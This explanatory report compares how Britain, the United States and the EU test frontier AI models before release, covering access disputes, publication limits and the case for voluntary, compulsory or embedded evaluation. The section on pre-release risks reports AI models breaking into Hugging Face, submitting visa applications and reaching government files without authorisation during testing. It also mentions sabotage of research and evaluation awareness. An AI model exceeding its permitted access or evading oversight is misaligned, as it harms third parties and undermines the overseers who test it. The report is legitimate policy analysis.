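| Who decides what to publish? | The institute and its department, with limits for security and commercial secrets | The centre, subject to instructions from the White House | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |

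### Which government tests first

Britain's access to new models depends largely on decisions made elsewhere. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute their newest models until US agencies had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, citing Politico, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

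Neither company said publicly what it would do. When Bloomberg asked, OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic didn't immediately reply. Anthropic appears to have complied, since it hadn't given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* describes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the Business and Trade Committee that no organisation outside the US had received that model. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

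The request may well be a better explanation for the missing test of Mythos 5.1 than the institute's own security incident in July. MPs had already heard that month that the United States was delaying British access to some models. But the institute did get access to Astra, which came out only two days after Mythos 5.1. Either US agencies had finished with Astra in time, or the policy was less consistent than the official suggested.

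The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute, and Narayan announced the next day that Britain would keep its access. The White House and the two companies didn't immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report. Narayan told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation of models. He also said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

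So the companies are free to cooperate again, but it isn't clear from the public accounts whether US agencies still go first. The British institute sometimes gets less than a week with a model, and if an American test takes up most of the time before launch, the British test could be left with a few days. The US has a sensible reason to go first, since the owners of government systems need to quickly patch any holes a model can find, but they could do that while the British test ran. The two institutes tested models jointly in 2024, so they have experience of working at the same time.

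### What the US centre may publish

In June, White House officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the American centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they carried out the new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported this, citing unnamed sources, in an article that also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre continued to test models internally. Officials also had it take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

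The dispute was partly about who should control model testing. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did, and a national security memo from the same period left the centre out of its section on AI threats. OpenAI supported the centre in talks with the administration. This suggests that the centre's tests were useful to the company, though a developer also has reasons to prefer a civilian agency it knows.

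In a letter of 30 June, Senator Budd raised the halt with Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and asked for the centre to resume publication (Senator Budd's office, 2026). The *CAISI Letter* praises the centre for showing the public how Chinese models compare with American ones and where their security is weak. This is a clever argument to make to this White House because it presents openness as a way to compete with China.

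The halt hasn't been complete. In July the centre published its joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. In October the company Scale released DualChem, a test of chemistry risks that came from its partnership with the centre, as FedScoop reported. In November the centre published draft guidance on measuring uplift. These publications cover a foreign model and testing methods. The public no longer has a regular place to read the government's own results on leading American models, though few of those were published even before June.

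### Who the centre answers to

In November the Associated Press reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article, also published in La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, relies on two former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

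The report calls the centre "independent", but it sits inside a department whose secretary the president appoints, so the new arrangement may make little formal difference. The worry is about informal pressure. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, because more funding would not guarantee that the centre could publish unfavourable findings.

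The centre is in a poor position to resist pressure. In April, the White House forced out a new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. There is no published evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but so few results are public that outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

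Britain's institute has no legal guarantee of independence either, and it is part of a government that wants good relations with the companies the institute tests. Its publication record is better, and includes a detailed account of how its own tests led to attacks on real people. That record is partly due to its current staff and ministers, who could be replaced.

### The case for voluntary testing

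Supporters of voluntary testing say that a developer shares more with a tester it trusts than with one it fears. A law can require access to a model, but it is much harder to write a law that makes engineers explain how a filter works, admit which parts worry them, or meet the testers every week.

Considerable evidence supports this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic let both institutes attack prototypes of their safeguards and fixed what the testers found, in one case within a business day. The UK institute has tested models with their filters off and has sometimes received several checkpoints. Narayan knew of no country, at least outside the United States, that had obtained such access through legislation. Voluntary agreements can also start quickly. Britain was testing models within months of founding its institute, while the EU's enforcement powers took effect two years after the AI Act became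 law.

Skilled staff are scarce, too, and an agency legally required to test every model could spend much of their time on routine cases. The US centre's small budget would cover little of a compulsory programme. Long reviews would also create a backlog. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and Astra on 3 September, less than ten weeks apart, so 90-day tests of the two models would have overlapped.

An institute that needs a company's goodwill to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one. There is no public case of the UK institute softening a finding for this reason, and its reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have often embarrassed both companies. But this is hard to check because companies and governments keep most of the terms of their testing agreements secret.

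### The case for compulsory testing

The best argument for making testing mandatory is that a voluntary scheme may miss the model that most needs a test. Careless companies have more to fear from testers than careful ones, and a company under commercial pressure can withdraw just when its model becomes more dangerous. The case of Mythos 5.1 shows that even a company with a long record of cooperation can leave a tester out. xAI and Meta were also not among the companies that Narayan named to MPs in July.

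A law that made testing compulsory could also set a minimum testing period, which would end tests of less than a week. No company wants to wait a month while its rivals launch, but a rule that applied to all of them would remove most of that disadvantage.

Legal powers to test are less certain to lead to publication. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes vehicles, publishes the data and sets standards. But the 90-day review in the draft American order would have involved security agencies, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that public findings were unlikely to continue if such agencies gained more control. The EU's powers come with duties of confidentiality. A government that wants its testers to publish has to require this separately in law.

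A country's power to compel companies is also limited outside its borders. A British law couldn't have settled the September dispute, because the obstacle was a request from the companies' own government. Such a law wouldn't reach the Chinese developers of open-weight models either.

China has required public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch since its Interim Measures took effect in August 2023. Britain, the United States and the EU have no compulsory government test before release, so the evidence for requiring one there comes mostly from gaps in the voluntary system. A law could most easily close the basic gaps by requiring companies to tell the government about new models, give testers access for a minimum number of days, and let testers disclose that a test took place. Companies and testers could still agree on deeper access themselves, which is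 where trust has achieved the most. However, in a country like Britain, companies might respond to such a law by offering only the legal minimum.

### Models at work before their release

All of these rules set deadlines counting back from a model's public release. But a model can do harm before then, because its developer first tests it, gives it tools and uses it inside the company.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Between May and August, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the US State Department's website during testing, according to MeriTalk, citing the New York Times. In September, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Mint's article links that incident to testing.

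This weakens the case for pre-deployment tests more for some dangers than for others. Criminals and terrorists can't normally use a model until its developer releases it, so a test shortly before launch is early enough to check for misuse risks, provided nobody steals the model first. But the danger from a model that acts outside its instructions starts when staff first connect it to the internet or to the company's own systems, so a test a week before launch may come months too late. It may also come too late to catch sabotage of research, since the model could already have helped to build its successor.

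Moving the government's test earlier would only partly solve this. A developer keeps changing a model during training, so an early result goes out of date quickly. Models have also reached real systems during tests, as the UK institute found in July.

The law barely covers companies' internal use of models. Under the AI Act's preamble, a model that a company uses only for its own processes generally doesn't count as on the market. California's 2025 law SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't give the state a right to test the models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). From these disclosures, a government would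 at least learn when a model had started doing serious work inside a company.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A more ambitious answer is to place outside evaluators inside the companies, where they would follow a model through training and internal use instead of waiting for the developer to send a finished version. Evaluators who were there all year could read records of the model's daily work, which are harder to fake than a test scenario. This arrangement would help with evaluation awareness, because the model would be doing real tasks, and would remove much of the rush before a launch.

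Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, and committed Anthropic to the idea without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord that includes internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and by November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

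An outside auditor who occasionally checks a company's controls might not see what its models do each day. The pledges also leave the companies in charge. In November the Associated Press noted that Amodei and Altman were promoting independent evaluation firms, but that the companies could limit those firms' access or stop using them. An evaluator who works among a company's staff and depends on it for the next contract may also struggle to stay independent.

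Clayton has suggested that the way the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk could be a model for AI. Banking is a close parallel, because supervisors have long worked on site at the largest American banks. Those supervisors have a legal right to see the books, and the bank can't replace them if it dislikes their findings. Embedded AI evaluators would need similar protection so that their work didn't depend on the company's permission, and at least some of them would need to report to a government as well as to the company.

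It isn't clear what the government institutes would do under such a system. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. The embedded evaluators could sensibly handle daily observation, while the institutes run the tests that need secret knowledge, such as those on weapons. The institutes could also repeat some of the evaluators' work to check it. Neither government has proposed this publicly, and the US centre would need far more money and staff to do its part.
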